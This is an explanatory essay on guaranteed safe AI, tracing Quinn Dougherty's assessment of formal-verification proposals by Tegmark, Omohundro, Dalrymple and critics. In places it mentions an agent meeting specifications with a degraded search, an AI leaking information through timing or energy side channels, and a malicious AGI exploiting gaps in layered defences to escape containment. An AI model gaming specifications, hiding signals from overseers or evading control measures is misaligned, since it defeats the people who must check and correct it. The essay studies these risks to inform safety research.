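# Quinn Dougherty's assessment of guaranteed safe AI

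## What do the two proposals promise?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee of safe behaviour, comparable to the certification that aircraft and nuclear plants must pass. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and outlined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A year earlier, in *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had argued more boldly that people can be sure of controlling very capable AI only if it comes with mathematical proofs that it meets human requirements. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Both proposals rely on formal verification, which uses machine-checked logic to prove that a program or design meets a stated specification.

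Quinn Dougherty, who supports part of this agenda and rejects part of it, is a proof engineer. Proof engineers write proofs about programs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks every step. In *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment* (February 2023), Dougherty described themself as four years into working with proof assistants, mentioned a customer who had once paid them well for verification work, and admitted to four or five failed attempts at solving AI alignment. They started the newsletter "Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI" in July 2024 and warned readers that their career biased them towards plans that would use their skills. They later worked with Tegmark and others on a collection of verification tasks for language models, published in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2025 they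 renamed the newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) and took a grant for strategy work on that question. The editions on the forum LessWrong, where they post as Quinn, run to June–July 2026. Dougherty has also been hiring for formal-methods work on data centres secure enough to resist the most capable attackers.

### A sorting function, proved correct

A tester would check a function that sorts lists of numbers by running it on a few thousand lists and looking at the results. A proof covers every list, but somebody first has to write a specification, which is a formula in a chosen logic that defines what "sorts" means.

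The obvious attempt is to require that the output be in increasing order. A program that throws its input away and returns the empty list meets this requirement perfectly, since an empty list has no two items out of order. So the specification needs another clause: the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. *Specifications in Practice*, a unit from a programming course in Lean, arrives at a formula that reads, for a candidate function *f*:

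*for every list l, f(l) is in order and f(l) is a permutation of l.*

Researchers use the same two-part statement, as in *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026). They also make the beginner's mistake. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their specifications by hand, they found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. In some, a language model had dropped something while translating between programming languages, and in others, the people who wrote them had not fully captured the plain-language task description.

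A finite proof can cover infinitely many lists because every list is either empty or a single item in front of a shorter list. It is enough to prove that the program is correct for the empty list, and that if it is correct for the shorter list, it is also correct for the longer one. The course's program, insertion sort, works the same way. It sorts everything after the first item, then inserts the first item where it belongs. The proof needs two facts about the insertion step, and Lean checks the rest. The step must keep an ordered list ordered, and it must add the new item without losing or adding any others.

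This proof eliminates the difference between what the specification requires and what the program does, which Dougherty calls the spec-implementation gap in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (October 2025). It does not eliminate the world-spec gap, which is the difference between the specification and what matters in the real world. The empty-list program had no spec-implementation gap because it did exactly what the formula required, but the formula was wrong.

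Even the repaired formula constrains only input and output. Insertion sort finishes quickly on a list that is already in order and slowly on a reversed one, so someone who can time the program but can't see the data can learn how disordered the data was. Security engineers call this a side channel, a means of attack or leakage, such as timing or power use, that the specification does not describe. Specifications do omit running time in practice. In one test from *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software, an AI agent replaced a fast search with a slow item-by-item scan that was easier to reason about, and still met all 49 specifications. Dougherty sometimes lists side channels next to the world-spec gap and sometimes counts them as part of it. The distinction matters little, since a proof of the program does not address either one.

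### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply this technique beyond sorting, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They assume that the AGI is malicious or serves someone who is. They consider training a model towards human preferences useful but inadequate, because it makes bad behaviour rarer but not impossible.

Their argument for "the only path" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem (not the more famous incompleteness theorem), which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. In theory the infrastructure could be safe without anyone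 having written the proof down, but then people would have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake. Their proposal therefore requires explicit proofs that a machine can check.

This seems right for a fully described finite machine, since one could in principle settle any such property by checking every state. The argument is weaker for other systems. The theorem only guarantees a violation in some world consistent with the axioms, which may not be ours. Even if a proof exists, nobody may be able to find it, or it may be too long to store. If the system is physical, the axioms must also be true of it, which is the world-spec gap again.

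The plan is more than an abstract argument because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The proof language Metamath has a checker of about 300 lines of Python. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker, and could leave the program and its proof to an AI they do not trust. As evidence that AI could find the proofs, Tegmark and Omohundro cited systems that had proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. They also noted that splitting a proof into parts shortens the search. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each added symbol, finding a proof of 40 symbols means searching 2⁴⁰ strings, about a trillion, while finding two separate proofs of 20 symbols means searching 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, about two million.

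They do not expect the finished systems to be neural networks, a view they call controversial. The inner workings of a language model look far too messy to verify. They argue that networks are useful during learning because gradients show how to improve them at each step, but once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional software could run it just as efficiently. They propose using networks to discover algorithms and another method to extract them. A language model might write the code directly. Alternatively, another AI might analyze the trained network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a network's internal parts carry out, and rewrite its findings as code.

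Tegmark described a small demonstration in a talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then analyzed the network and produced a Python program for the same task. They moved the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. As Tegmark says, this is a toy example. The specification is easy to write because everybody knows what addition should do, but nobody has a comparable formula for giving good medical advice. The proof also covers only the extracted program, so that program has to be used in place of the network.

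Verified code is little help if an attacker can run something else, so the proposal extends to hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro take up George Necula's 1990s idea of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof of its compliance, and add chips that cannot run anything without such a proof. A DNA synthesiser would operate only when given a proof that its product is safe, and a drone would need a similar proof to fly. They also suggest AI with a built-in expiry date, AI that works only in certain places, and processors that stop when a regulator cuts off their supply of cryptographic tokens. Sensors would detect tampering and trigger the erasure of secret keys. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors catch every physically possible attack.

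Much of this does not exist, and the paper presents it as a list of challenge problems. Requirements such as "don't harm humans" are hard to specify, but the paper says the work can begin with easier ones, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. The goal still extends to the physical world. In the talk, Tegmark asks for harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics" and proposes a ban on AGI that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds. A later list of projects in *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) includes a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked.

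### A guarantee from three components

The sorting function needed no description of the world, because its specification relates inputs to outputs. "Never take an action that injures someone" is different, since whether it holds depends on what happens after the output leaves the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore build their guarantee from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
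- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides an auditable certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

Under their definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. In their example of screening DNA orders, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and the system must verify for each sequence that the risk stays below a conservative bound.

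Even a flawless proof of safety "relative to the world model" can give a weak guarantee in reality, as a simple calculation in the paper shows. Suppose that a proof shows an AI's policy to be safe for *n* steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps but only 37% over a thousand. The paper suggests verifying over shorter periods, monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready.

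They also grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Scale | Weak end | Middle | Strong end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | None, or a trained black-box simulator | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Verified abstractions of physical law (4); no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds (5) |
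| Safety specification | 0–7 | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3); logic with neural components for some human concepts (4) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6); everything humans might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier | 0–10 | No guarantee, or ad hoc testing | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4–5) | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including outright proof (9); a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

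By their account, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where one can at least calculate what share of possible cases the check has covered. A single system can mix levels, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely. The scales rank levels by their benefit, not by the odds of achieving them, so a high ranking doesn't mean that anyone knows how to reach that level.

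Dalrymple and colleagues limit their claims in several ways. They do not claim to have invented the three-part architecture, which they trace to a program that Newell and Simon published in 1961. They grant that there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees, such as extracting an interpretable policy from a network and proving things about that policy directly. They want their methods used alongside empirical testing, and they endorse defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection (Dougherty prefers to speak of Swiss cheese, whose slices have holes that do not line up). They also note that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the underlying hardware. The paper is not quite consistent about whether the approach is necessary, since the abstract promises an argument for its "necessity" but the conclusion says only that it "may be necessary".

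### Where the two papers differ in strength

Goldhaber and Omohundro accurately describe the 2023 proposal as one member of the 2024 family, but their description leaves out how much more the 2023 paper claims. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that proof is the only path to a guarantee of control, although in places they say only that it "may be". The larger group does not claim this.

The proposals also differ over what counts as a guarantee. The 2023 paper calls for proofs that a violation cannot happen, whoever the attacker is. The 2024 definition accepts those proofs, but also an upper bound on the probability of harm, and even an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing power. A system that probably fails less than once in a million uses could meet the 2024 definition but would fall well short of what Tegmark asked for in the talk.

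The proposals' demands on the world model differ in the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware proofs that rest on physics, which Dalrymple and colleagues place at level 4 and call "very ambitious". Their own framework allows audited causal models with explicit uncertainty. Tegmark and Omohundro would also mostly replace neural networks with verified code, while Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how developers produce the AI. The network can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe. This last difference is smaller than the others, because Tegmark and Omohundro also accept that an inscrutable AI could supply safety proofs for the actions it recommends.

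Roughly, Dougherty wants quantitative guarantees as one layer of protection among several, but doubts that anyone can prove a physical system safe against every attacker.

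## Which claims does Dougherty think go too far?

In February 2023, more than a year before guaranteed safe AI had a name, Dougherty told LessWrong readers to stop expecting computer-checked proofs to align AI. In *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment*, they called formal verification for alignment "the trick that never works" and wrote that anyone who hopes otherwise is probably making at least one of four mistakes. Two of these are treating a proof one has not understood as conclusive and assuming that a practical specification language can express what people care about. The other two, listed first and third, explain more about which later proposals Dougherty could accept.

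### The wrong gap

Dougherty holds that the first mistake is to worry about the gap between the specification and the implementation, which a proof closes, when the gap between the world and the specification does more damage. They compare a specification to a map and see little value in software that follows a bad map perfectly. The proof may even do harm by giving a team a false sense of security and less reason to look for the errors that remain.

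In the comments, a reader suggested writing out the assumptions behind each alignment proposal in a proof assistant. Dougherty was unenthusiastic, because "formal methods do not second guess assumptions". The user states an assumption as a premise, and the software takes it as given. The reader's example was the assumption that a model trained only to predict its data never behaves strategically. Any reassuring theorems derived from that assumption would be worthless if it were false.

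Dougherty is clearly right about what a proof covers, but whether the world-spec gap hurts *more* depends on the system. Attackers often break into ordinary software through bugs that make the program do something its designers never intended, and a proof can rule those out. The world-spec gap dominates when the specification has to define "aligned" or "harmless". Dougherty was writing about alignment, so their ranking holds there, but it doesn't apply to every use of proofs.

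### "The proof is not the product"

The third mistake is commercial. Dougherty takes extinction scenarios seriously only if the dangerous AI comes from a firm that makes something people want. A proof about alignment therefore matters only if such a firm uses it. Dougherty doubts that one would, because a firm that cares about proofs attracts staff who share that interest and puts off staff who care about users. As an illustration, they invite readers to compare the prices of two cryptocurrencies, Ethereum, which moved fast and broke things, and Cardano, which invested in formal verification. They concede in a footnote that Ethereum's head start most likely explains the difference, so the example does little to support the argument.

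Suppose a firm manages to hire both a proof team and a product team. The proof team is too slow for the product team, the two resent each other, and investors press the firm to fire the proof engineers. A regulator, which Dougherty calls an "FDA-But-For-Software", might forbid the firing. Dougherty grants that this would provide real assurance against some threats, but not against extinction, because if everybody is dead, it makes no difference that the regulator would have punished the firm.

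That last step covers only punishment after the fact. Drug regulators withhold approval until they see evidence, and Tegmark proposes the same treatment for AGI in *Provably Safe AI*. The point about cost is also weaker now, because Dougherty was thinking of proofs that people write by hand, and language models can now write many of them. The point about motive holds up better, since without a law, a firm still has to want the proof.

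### Safety as a matter of degree

By July 2024 Dougherty was writing a newsletter in support of guaranteed safe AI. They expected readers to ask what had changed, and explained that the proposals had. Their earlier posts had mostly responded to a very strong claim, that alignment could be captured in specifications and an AI proved correct. Dougherty was drawn to the new proposals by their "swiss cheese matter-of-degree mindset", which advocates of the stronger claim usually lacked.

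This account is a little generous, because the 2023 post opens by dismissing a much weaker idea than the one Dougherty later said they had been answering, namely that proofs are even "a part of" a viable alignment strategy. But Dougherty had already softened their position in the comments. An engineer who worked on software for autonomous cars suggested proving modest facts about the code around a neural network, such as that a module does not leak memory or runs in predictable time. Dougherty agreed, and wanted to throw "the kitchen sink" at every component that is not learned. So Dougherty's view did change in 2024, but not by much.

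Dougherty was less receptive to Tegmark and Omohundro. In August 2024, Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argued that formal verification could not deliver strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Dougherty agreed with much of the critique in that month's newsletter and described the disagreements as mostly a matter of emphasis. They wrote that the Tegmark and Omohundro paper "failed to convey a swisscheesey worldview" and sounded too much like the position Dougherty had attacked in 2023.

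Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million as long as the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. If we assume that harm always occurs when the model is wrong, the overall bound is 0.01 + 0.000001, or about 1%. Making the proof's limit a thousand times lower would leave the total at about 1%, while halving the chance of a wrong model would cut the total roughly in half.

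If three layers of protection each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. That is a tenth of the failure rate of the proof alone. Adding the proof as a fourth independent layer reduces joint failure to about one in 100,000. A proof with a 1% hole is therefore an excellent additional layer, though a poor sole defence against catastrophe.

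This comparison assumes that the layers fail independently. If a common cause makes all three of the original layers fail 2% of the time, and each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, then the chance that all three fail at once rises to just over 2%, and the stack is worse than the proof alone.

The arithmetic also assumes that layers fail by chance. Tegmark and Omohundro assume a malicious AGI, which would search for holes in every layer and exploit them all at once. Layers would then often fail together, so adding more mediocre ones would help much less. This is a serious objection to the Swiss cheese approach, but the proof would be vulnerable too, because the same AGI would also search for whatever the world model leaves out.

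### Omohundro's alternative

Dickson focuses on that weakness in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Formal verification works on fully specified rules and symbols, but Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with the rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. In one of Dickson's examples, NASA's Perseverance Mars lander, the guarantee covered only the internal design of the onboard software. Nobody had proved that the landing would succeed, or that a defective transistor would not crash the software.

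Omohundro replied that critics had reversed the implication. He and Tegmark had argued that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists, not that formal methods can secure any safety property one might want. He added that the proof is worth writing down where this is practical. Complicated systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so he thinks designers will have to work from explicit formal models, and that if people don't do this, powerful AIs will.

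The phrase "where this is practical" limits the claim so much that Dickson could accept the whole implication and still say that nobody can produce the proofs for a drone or a DNA synthesiser.

Omohundro makes a better argument in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a long defence by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper. He observes that engineers design the systems they want to be sure of, so they do not have to describe the world as they find it. Semiconductor specialists, for example, write design rules that give strong guarantees that a chip will behave as intended. In effect, they narrow the world-spec gap by building a piece of the world to fit the specification. Omohundro would apply the same approach to existing safety rules. In reply to Dickson, he cited the CrowdStrike software flaw of 2024, which he estimated cost $5 billion, and Boeing aircraft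 that broke apart in the air, as cases where people knew what safety required and did not do it. With a formal model of each system, one could check that its builders had followed the rules.

Dougherty reports that Omohundro once told them by email that he would rather try to close the world-spec gap than fully embrace defence in depth. So the two disagree on substance as well as tone. Omohundro understands the objection and thinks engineering can overcome it.

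Omohundro may well be right about ordinary wear and accidents, since design rules have a good record there. Attackers are harder to guard against, and he accepts that a defence against physical attack needs a model of the device and a proof that holds against some class of adversary, which goes beyond common practice. But somebody has to choose that class, and a cleverer adversary may fall outside it, so the proof narrows the gap without closing it.

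DNA synthesis, an example in both position papers, shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, who maintains widely used software-testing tools, ridiculed the example in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that proving a sequence harmless would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, along with quantum chemistry. He also said that about 40% of the RNA in the human body is unidentified.

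Omohundro replies that he never proposed to predict harm. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This answers the objection, but it leaves the biological judgments to the board. The proof would show only that the machine follows the list, so people would still have to trust that the list is right.

Ammann defends the more ambitious version. She argues that one could guarantee that a virus will not infect people by checking every pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any could let the virus in. This would not require simulating a body. She grants that the test would rule out some useful gene therapies and that the whole scheme is too hard at present. The test also covers less than the DNA-screening example of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specification has to exclude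 toxins as well as pathogens.

### A model that is vague but right

The virus test is an example of Ammann's general reply to Dickson, which is that a world model can be imprecise and still support a guarantee. The model needs to be sound, meaning that everything it predicts is true. A prediction that the temperature will be exactly 43 degrees will usually be wrong, but a prediction that it will stay below 50 may always be right, and that is enough if the equipment is safe below 50. A model of this kind is called a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could happen and some things that could not. It also reduces the dependence on exact starting conditions.

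In terms of the invented numbers above, Ammann is trying to reduce the 1%. A vaguer model is less likely to be wrong, so the overall bound improves. But a model on which anything might happen, though sound, would force a verifier to reject every action. It is still unclear whether systems worth worrying about have models vague enough to be true but precise enough to permit anything useful. Hatfield-Dodds, replying under the post, called the claim that this is feasible "risible", but neither of them settles the question. Ammann's nearest example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers trained it in simulation and approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. That was good enough to beat most human players, but, as she says, the approximation came with no certified limit on its error.

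In case the world model is wrong, Ammann repeats the 2024 paper's advice to monitor the running system and keep a backup ready. She also describes a design with two controllers, one advanced and one conservative. The verifier checks that the conservative controller could still rescue the system after the next couple of steps, and hands control to it as soon as that would no longer be true. This is much easier than proving that the advanced controller will be safe forever. But the verifier uses the world model to decide what counts as recoverable, so an error in the model can still invalidate the result.

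Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing fault. Ammann would tie the certificate to the system cryptographically, and agrees that one must then be able to trust the hardware. She argues more broadly that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit so others can inspect them. This is a fair defence, and it sounds much like Dougherty's own view.

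Dougherty also limits the method to domains that science understands well and that chaos does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. She does want it to contain AI systems that can exploit human psychology or copy themselves out of a company's servers but cannot discover new physics by computation alone.

Those two statements are in tension. One commenter, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. The post contains a partial answer. If the AI must prove both that its solution meets the specification and that no other solution does, it can choose only whether to answer, which passes at most one bit of information to the people outside. Another commenter pointed out that the AI might pass more by varying how long it takes or how much energy it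 uses, which is a side channel again. Few tasks people want done have exactly one correct solution, however. For tasks with more than one, Ammann would relax the requirement to a limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry.

Hatfield-Dodds complained more broadly that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about the urgent need for guarantees on near-future AI when arguing for importance. He acknowledged that these were often different people. He had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and turned down an offer to co-author it. In early 2025 he called the agenda "vaporware". Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and funded projects were still under way.

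### Is it Swiss cheese, and is it guaranteed?

Dougherty mostly agrees with Hatfield-Dodds's talk. They have noted with approval that he makes the same point about the world-spec gap as they do in the first mistake they describe. In the discussion under Ammann's post, they explained that they work on guaranteed safe AI anyway because the talk does not address the points their own view depends on.

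Dougherty argues that proofs about each module, and about each connection between modules, confine the remaining errors to the world model and the specification. In their view, producing those proofs takes engineering but no conceptual breakthrough. Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme on guaranteed safe AI, does need conceptual work to make the world-spec gap small enough, but Dougherty thinks that work looks easier than the conceptual problems elsewhere in AI safety. They also expect the approach to benefit as language models improve.

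This fits with the 2023 post, because the world-spec gap can be the worst problem with proofs, and dealing with it can still be easier than aligning an AI directly. But Dougherty gives no argument for this judgement, and somebody who shares Dickson's view of physics and biology has no reason to accept it.

Ammann did not recognise the description of guaranteed safe AI that had won Dougherty over. When Dougherty mentioned giving a talk that presented the approach as a source of Swiss cheese, she asked what the case for this was, since it did not match how she thought of it. Dougherty was surprised, because Ammann's post says the approach is no panacea, and Dougherty considers anything that is not a panacea to be Swiss cheese.

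That definition is too loose. A single barrier with a known 1% failure rate is not a panacea, but it is not several layers either, so the arithmetic of layers doesn't apply to it. Dougherty's July 2024 phrase conflated the idea that safety comes in degrees with the idea that it comes from stacking imperfect defences. The 2024 paper clearly supports the first. A third commenter sensibly interpreted the second to mean that guaranteed safe AI is one slice of Swiss cheese and the whole portfolio of safety work is the cheese. Ammann could easily accept this, since she argues for a portfolio herself and her monitors and fallback controllers are effectively extra layers. Dougherty later said, similarly, that a single verified module may be solid cheddar, but the security of the whole system remains Swiss cheese.

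If so, Dougherty argued in the same discussion, "guaranteed" is a misnomer, because a guarantee does not suggest holes. People had already been arguing about the name for some months. *September 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) reported an exchange about a worked example on self-driving cars, whose critics had mostly objected to unstated assumptions. One critic, Tom Dietterich, suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", so that researchers could measure progress by how far they shrink the assumptions. Another participant had given similar advice when the term was first coined, but had since come to like "guarantee", because shops also guarantee their goods and nobody takes that for a mathematical proof. Dougherty agreed that a system's safety can only be proved up to some set of assumptions, and hoped people would be clearer about which ones.

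The shop uses the word in a sense close to the 2024 paper's. Dalrymple and colleagues promise "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which need not be absolute. When Dickson accused advocates of promising failure rates of 0%, Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that the paper doesn't promise this and that its specifications may contain probabilities. He is right about that paper, but the accusation is much more accurate for Tegmark and Omohundro.

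Hatfield-Dodds made a similar mistake when he wrote that monitoring a running system is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if one really had a guarantee. If a guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, it makes sense to monitor whether the model is still accurate. But he knew the proposal well enough to have been offered co-authorship, and he still read "guarantee" as absolute, which is decent evidence for Dougherty's complaint about the name.

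## Which of the three components does Dougherty think can be built?

Dougherty thinks the verifier can be partly built. They expect AI to routinely prove that code meets a specification, but they don't expect anyone to prove much about the neural network that wrote the code. They think specifications can be written for a narrow class of programs, and they regard world models of physical systems as exciting but far off.

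### A lock that nobody can pick

In August 2024 Dougherty suggested testing guaranteed safe AI on a small, well-understood piece of mechanical engineering, such as the unpickable lock on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects. The test would need a model of basic physics, a description in logic of every part and how the parts fit together, and software that simulates an attacker.

A lock is one of the easiest physical systems to model because it has few moving parts. Omohundro explains that pickers exploit a design in which the same parts read the key and check it, which lets an attacker feel when a single pin is at the right height. A lock with five pins and ten possible heights per pin has 100,000 possible keys, but a picker who can test each pin separately needs at most 50 tries. Omohundro would physically separate the parts that read the key from the parts that check it, so that nothing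 within the attacker's reach reveals anything about the right key. He acknowledges that the proof would depend on a definition of mechanical picking and on an accurate enough model of the physics.

Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" and bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that it would fail. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has proved that a design resists mechanical picking and has made at least three copies of it. If somebody does, experts who know the design have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber later put his chances of winning below 10%, because he had expected a relevant physical project to start within six months and none had. If he loses for that reason, the result will be better evidence of how enthusiastic people were about the project than of whether such a lock is possible.

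The discussion of the terms was more informative, because even for a lock, people were soon arguing about the specification instead of the physics. One commenter wanted the two to agree beforehand on what counts as picking, and suggested excluding a robot arm that takes the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another replied that any definition will have holes nobody anticipated, and that finding a good one is a large part of the problem.

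David Manheim, who wrote the self-driving-car example behind the September 2024 argument over the name, had a similar experience. He kept adding assumptions that commenters found missing, eventually even to the post's title. These assumptions matter because a car's stopping distance depends on the road. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 71 metres. On ice, where it might manage only 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 465. A proof that a 75-metre gap is enough therefore holds on a dry road but not on ice. The car could measure the road's grip and adjust, but then the proof assumes that the sensor works. Dougherty concludes that one can prove safety only up to stated assumptions. Such proofs can still be useful, but somebody has to check that the assumptions hold on the road.

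### Writing down what people want

Dougherty is comfortable with specifications for pure functions like the sorting function, which only compute an output from an input. A program that sends an email or moves a motor also has what programmers call effects, and in October 2025 Dougherty described getting specifications to cover those as "far future space age scifi tech". They still like the ambition. In an early 2026 edition of *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, they called guaranteed safe AI and Safeguarded AI "controversial scifi", and said they had rolled their eyes at an earlier version for a few days but had been rooting for them ever since.

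Dougherty does not expect specifications to work for human values or for mechanical engineering, though Omohundro disagrees about mechanical engineering. Dougherty thinks a powerful optimiser would find something there that satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose, as the program that returned an empty list did. This view is hard to reconcile with the lock, which is mechanical engineering. Dougherty may have changed their mind after August 2024, or may have always seen the lock as an experiment that could fail.

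All of this assumes that people know what they want and only have trouble putting it into logic. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, questions that assumption in *Specifications Don't Exist*. It argues that once a good specification exists, verifying a system is "merely expensive". It thinks a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, would cost less than a run of Marvel films. But a web browser has no such specification, because nobody can state precisely what a web browser is.

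Galois spent several years trying to formalise PDF, but its formal specification described neither what real PDF readers do nor what they ought to do, even though the format has a well-maintained standard. People blame the reader program when a document won't open, so every reader repairs malformed documents, each a little differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not say whether most of them were good or bad.

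Galois also had trouble getting specifications from clients. Some produced two slides and others a 7,000-page requirements document. When Galois found that a system violated its specification, the client might say that it didn't matter, or that they had changed that part six months ago. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (very small operating-system cores) are exceptions because they have a clear boundary, a clean mathematical description, and users who agree on what they should do. Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify all of these and then get stuck, because AI can't tell them what to want from a system.

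Dougherty recognised this as a different kind of pessimism from their own and called it the elicitation problem, or the problem of elicitation and validation. The world-spec gap concerns a specification that exists but is wrong about something that matters, while the elicitation problem is that nobody has settled what the specification should be. Dougherty wants somebody to fund an organisation to work on it.

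They had made a similar point in September 2024, when they warned readers not to assume a program is safe because it passes Lean's checks. Those checks don't show which staff permissions make bribery easier, or whether the starting conditions given to a flight simulation send the plane into a hillside. Dougherty thought language models could do much of the tedious work of coding such requirements, but people would then have to ask where the specification came from. Researchers at a 2025 seminar on *Specification Engineering* shared this worry and wanted new ways to validate specifications written by language models, since nothing guarantees their quality.

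The problem is less severe for security than Galois' title suggests. Galois points out that the Rust programming language's compiler enforces a very simple specification, that a program will not make memory errors. Developers can require this of a browser without defining "browser", and it rules out many serious attacks. But a list of forbidden errors falls far short of a specification of safe behaviour for an AI, which has no clear boundary and whose users disagree about what it should do.

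### Proofs about the network

A verifier could check either the code that an AI writes or the learned component, which is the trained network itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to verify trained networks. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input to draw on. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs. For each one, the researchers wanted to prove that its accuracy over all possible inputs is at least a certain value.

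There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so one can run them all. This proves the exact accuracy, but every number added to the input multiplies the work by at least 64. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do the task. Raising a number by one makes the attention head give it about 3.4 times as much weight, and the head then copies whatever it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number. Using part of this explanation, they only had to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers and could derive a bound for the rest. Using more of it, they could avoid checking even those sequences one by one.

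| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee weakens because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Omohundro has given a simple example. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a method that treats the two *x*'s as independent can show only that the answer lies between −1 and 1. Gross and colleagues found the same difficulty on a larger scale. Each part of a network contains apparent noise that nobody can explain. The noise may do little harm in practice, but the worst case grows as it passes from part to part, until the bound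 rules nothing out.

Dougherty welcomed the paper in July 2024 as "a big leap forward", but had reservations because no proof assistant had checked the proofs and because work on guaranteed safe AI tends to verify models' outputs rather than the models themselves. By October 2025, they considered the paper "approximately a negative result". Dougherty wrote that it had been the last chance to verify neural networks in time to matter, and that the proofs would require far too many resources for real models. They now call applying formal methods to the learned component a "nonstarter".

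The two verdicts can be reconciled, since a paper can be a big advance and also show how far there is to go. Dougherty had said in 2023 that a great deal would have to go right in interpretability before proofs about networks became useful. But they slightly misdescribe the amount of computation required, saying it is barely better than cubic in the width of the model. The cubic term in the paper is the size of the vocabulary, the number of distinct symbols the network can read. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and inputs of 1,000 symbols, the paper's formula for the middle row gives roughly 10²¹ operations, far fewer than it takes to train a large language model.

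But that formula is for a network with one layer, and real models have dozens. A bigger problem is the loss of 25 percentage points between the second and third rows, even though the researchers understood the network very well. The task of finding the largest of four numbers also has a perfect specification, which nobody has for a chatbot. So Dougherty seems right about where this line of work stands, although loose bounds are as much of an obstacle as the computation required.

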